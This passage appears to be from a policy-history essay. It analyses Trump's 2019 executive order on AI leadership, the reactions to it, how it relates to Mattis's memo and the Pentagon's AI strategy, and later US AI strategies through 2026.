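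These policies were real, but they did not form a national plan. The statement set no goal for the country as a whole and did not mention China. Kratsios defended the light-touch approach in his summit speech that day, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published. He promised that the government would not dictate what companies researched or accept "international commitments rooted in fear of worst-case scenarios". Given these views, he had less reason than Mattis to want a national plan.

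Trump was on poor terms with the companies that such a plan would need. In the week of the Times story, he said Google's search results were unfair and talked of a possible "antitrust situation" with Google, Amazon and Facebook. VentureBeat's writer thought he should be asking them about a national strategy instead. *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence* (O'Brien, 2019) reports that by December the White House had invited the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Qualcomm to suggest how the country could dominate AI and other new technologies.

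### What Trump ordered

A strategy needs goals, people responsible for reaching them, money, and a way to measure progress. Executive Order 13859 is strong on assigning responsibility, weak on funding, and somewhere in between on goals and measures of progress.

The overall goal, in *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), is to "sustain and enhance" the country's leading position in AI research and use. Trump set out five principles for getting there:

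- The country should drive technological breakthroughs in government, industry and universities.
- It should develop technical standards and reduce barriers to testing and using AI.
- It should train workers to develop and apply the technology.
- It should build public trust and protect civil liberties, privacy and "American values".
- It should open foreign markets to American AI while keeping critical technology away from rivals.

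The order then gives agencies six objectives, which overlap heavily with the principles. Agencies are to invest in research, share federal data and computing power, reduce barriers to AI's use, make standards resistant to attack, train researchers and users, and carry out a plan to protect the American advantage. None of the objectives has a numerical target or a deadline, whereas the Chinese government had committed itself to a 2030 deadline.

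Trump was much more specific about who had to do what. The Select Committee would coordinate the initiative, and its co-chairs would decide which agencies had to carry it out. Several tasks had deadlines within six months.

| Deadline in 2019 | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 (90 days) | White House budget office | Ask the public which federal data and models need better access or quality |
| May 12 (90 days) | Select Committee | Recommend steps on AI education and training |
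| June 11 (120 days) | National security adviser | Give the president a plan to protect the American advantage in AI |
| August 10 (180 days) | White House budget office | Tell agencies how to approach the regulation of AI |
| August 10 (180 days) | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Issue a plan for federal work on technical standards |
| August 10 (180 days) | Select Committee | Advise the president on cloud computing for federally funded research |

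In *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding*, an analysis for Bloomberg Government, Cornillie counted 11 such directives and noted that some restated existing work. Sharing government data with AI researchers, for example, had been federal policy since at least October 2016, when the Obama administration published its own AI strategy.

In a separate national security memorandum dated the same day, *Protecting the United States Advantage in Artificial Intelligence and Related Critical Technologies*, Trump also called for the plan due in June. The order allowed the national security adviser to keep all or part of the plan secret. Outsiders therefore know least about the part of the initiative that was probably closest to Mattis's concern about China.

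The order directs agency heads to "budget an amount for AI R&D that is appropriate for this prioritization", which leaves the sum to them. According to O'Brien, the administration responded that only Congress could appropriate funds. That is true, but a president can ask Congress for a specific amount, and Trump named none in the order.

He did require agencies to estimate each year how much they would spend on AI research and in which programs. This was a modest but useful step, because the government had not published a total. Cornillie put the Pentagon's request for AI-related programs in fiscal 2019 at about $1.9 billion, while Bloomberg Government could trace only about $592 million in unclassified AI contracts across all agencies in fiscal 2018. But a spending total measures the government's effort, so no one could have used it five years later to determine whether the United States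 had kept its lead.

### Reactions to the order

Supporters mostly valued the order for the attention it gave to AI. In *White House AI Executive Order and DoD AI Strategy* (2019), a set of comments from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen called the order important because it made AI a national priority in the coming budget and directed agencies to plan for using more of it. His colleague Kara Frederick admitted that it was "slim on the details" but thought this acceptable in a document meant to send a signal. Such a signal can matter inside agencies, many of which did not feel empowered to work on AI, according to Steve Harris, who sold computer systems to the government for Dell. He told Cornillie that their managers needed a mandate as well as funding.

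Critics wanted the order to include new funding. Amir Husain, who ran an AI company in Texas, asked Cornillie "What exactly is the strategy?" and complained that it did not contain "a single cent in new funding". Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said it would probably fail without more money. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that liked the order's priorities, said in Nextgov's *Trump signs order to accelerate AI development* (2019) that a transformative initiative would have to do more than "reprogram existing funds".

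If the total research budget stays the same, reprogramming funds for AI takes money from other research. Paul Scharre, another of the CNAS commentators, welcomed the order but warned that "cannibalizing other science funding" would hurt the country in the long run.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told The Washington Times (2019) that the order treated the effect on workers "almost as an after-thought", because it left retraining to existing programs. He also feared that a laissez-faire approach would overlook misuse of the technology.

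People disagreed about whether the order was a strategy. MuckRock's *The Trump administration orders government to speed up its use of AI* called it the first American declaration of a government-wide AI strategy. But later in 2019 Nurkin and Rodriguez, in *A Candle in the Dark*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, wrote that the United States had "yet to release a formal whole-of-government AI strategy". They found the order "useful, but vague". In the foreword, Ashton Carter, Mattis's predecessor as secretary of defense, agreed that no coherent strategy had appeared. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a strategy, and judged by goals, responsibility, money and measurement, the order was perhaps half of one.

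### Comparison with the memo

In his memo, Mattis reportedly told Trump that the United States was not keeping pace with China, but the order opens by calling the country "the world leader" in AI. It never names China, referring only to "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". Cornillie still took the order as a clear response to Beijing, and he was probably right. An administration that wants to reassure the public may well avoid admitting that a rival is catching up, even if its own defense secretary has said so in private.

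Trump also did not call for a "whole of country effort". The order binds federal agencies and requires them, where appropriate, to "explore opportunities" to work with companies, universities, charities and state governments. It oddly defines artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", so strictly speaking, a system that a private company built with its own money would not count.

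There is no commission in the order. Trump gave the coordinating role to the Select Committee, whose members were all federal officials.

The order addresses the "transformation of the human condition" only indirectly, in its passages on civil liberties, privacy, jobs and quality of life. It treats public trust largely as something the country needs "in order to fully realize the potential" of AI. Kissinger had asked what would happen to human reasoning if the technology succeeded, but the order did not require a report on that question.

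### The Pentagon's own strategy

On February 12, the day after Trump signed the order, the Department of Defense released a summary of its AI strategy. According to Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley*, the department developed the full strategy, which was classified, in 2018. Mattis was secretary throughout that year, so the summary probably reflects his department's thinking better than the order does, though he may not have written any of it.

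It is blunter about rivals, warning that China and Russia were investing in military AI in ways that could erode American advantages and "destabilize the free and open international order". It also lists the consequences of failing to adopt AI, including obsolete weapons, weaker alliances and a lower standard of living.

The strategy has five main parts. The Pentagon would apply AI to important missions, build shared data and tools so that units could run their own experiments, train and recruit specialists, work with companies, universities and allies, and lead in military ethics and AI safety. The JAIC would be the focal point. The plan also included work beyond defense, such as joint projects on wildfires, hurricanes and earthquakes that would help train thousands of AI experts for public service.

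Part of the intended audience was in Silicon Valley, where Google's employees had forced the company out of Project Maven the year before. Larry Lewis of the research organisation CNA told Axios that the document took a strong position that AI had "virtuous uses" in war, including protecting civilians. Cornillie went further and described a pledge to use AI only for defence. That is hard to reconcile with the summary's stated aim to "prevail on future battlefields".

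Like the order, the Pentagon's strategy came with no additional funding. Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense, told CNAS that the order, the Pentagon strategy, the JAIC and the NSCAI were so far "separate and distinct actions". He hoped the president and Congress would combine them into a coherent national plan, which is roughly what Mattis had reportedly asked for the previous May.

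### Whether the memo led to the order

The timing is consistent with Mattis's memo having influenced the order, since he asked for a national strategy in May 2018 and Trump signed one less than nine months later. The order's content is also slight evidence of influence. The White House statement of May 10 contained nothing about keeping American AI out of rivals' hands, but the order has a principle, an objective and a section on it. Somebody added this theme in between, and a complaint about China from the secretary of defense would have been one reason among several to do so. Washington was taking a harder line on China on many fronts that year, and the defense act that created the NSCAI also tightened the review of foreign investment in American technology companies.

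The obvious source of the rest of the order is OSTP, which drafted much of it, according to Cornillie. MuckRock noticed that the order echoed many conclusions of the White House summit on AI, which took place before Mattis sent the memo. The summit covered research, worker training and the removal of barriers, and all three became objectives in the order. Technology companies and academics were also pressing for a strategy. Other governments already had strategies, and by Nurkin and Rodriguez's count, Russia's forthcoming one would be the seventeenth national strategy.

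Mattis left office on January 1, 2019, six weeks before Trump signed the order, but he had seven months after the memo in which to argue for it, and Pentagon officials sat on the Select Committee throughout. A stronger reason to doubt that the memo influenced the order is that the order lacks the memo's two unusual ideas, the commission and the appeal to the human condition. The two documents share the request for a strategy, which many people were making.

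Kratsios later credited Trump, telling Fox News, "He recognized that it was critical for the U.S. to lead in AI." Officials generally credit the president they work for, so this is little evidence of who had persuaded Trump. The memo was probably a minor influence at most, adding support for something OSTP was already inclined to do.

Government records could change that judgement. The best evidence would be a note forwarding the memo to OSTP or the National Security Council and asking for action, or drafts of the order that changed soon after the memo arrived. A first-hand account from one of the drafters would also help. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public has been able to request papers from Trump's first term since January 2026. But the act lets a president restrict confidential advice from his advisers for up to 12 years, so a private memo from a cabinet secretary could stay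 closed until January 2033.

### Later strategies

Some of what the order lacked came later. In January 2021, at the end of Trump's first term, the White House opened a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office to oversee the national AI strategy and coordinate work among government, companies and universities. Congress had just written much of the 2019 initiative into law. It made the Select Committee permanent, required a yearly count of federal AI research spending, and in a separate act called for a plan to double that spending. The plan would not itself provide the money, but it would give Congress and the public a figure to hold the government to. The White House said a flag on the new office's seal stood for "an all-of-nation approach" to AI, which closely resembles Mattis's phrase.

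The AI Action Plan of July 2025, from Trump's second term, takes up the competitive side of the memo more openly than the order did. Its introduction on the government's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and presents "human flourishing" as one of the rewards for winning. The plan's three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Kratsios, by then the director of OSTP, presented the plan at a Washington think tank a week after its release, as CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025) records.

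On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a national security memorandum that told defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also addressed the Pentagon's dependence on companies that might refuse to help, a problem the department had faced under Mattis in Project Maven. In 2019 the Pentagon had tried to win such companies over by talking about ethics and disaster relief. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, explain that agencies must now end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their products. The memorandum followed a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred its model from lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Horowitz doubts that the country gains from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

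Trump's closest step toward the commission is the "Super Intelligence Force", which he announced on October 4, 2026, after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies, according to *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (CBS News, 2026). It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for, a broader question than Congress gave the NSCAI. But it looks more like a cabinet-level Select Committee than the panel of "eminent thinkers" that Kissinger had proposed. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its leaders, and the vice president, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks among its members.
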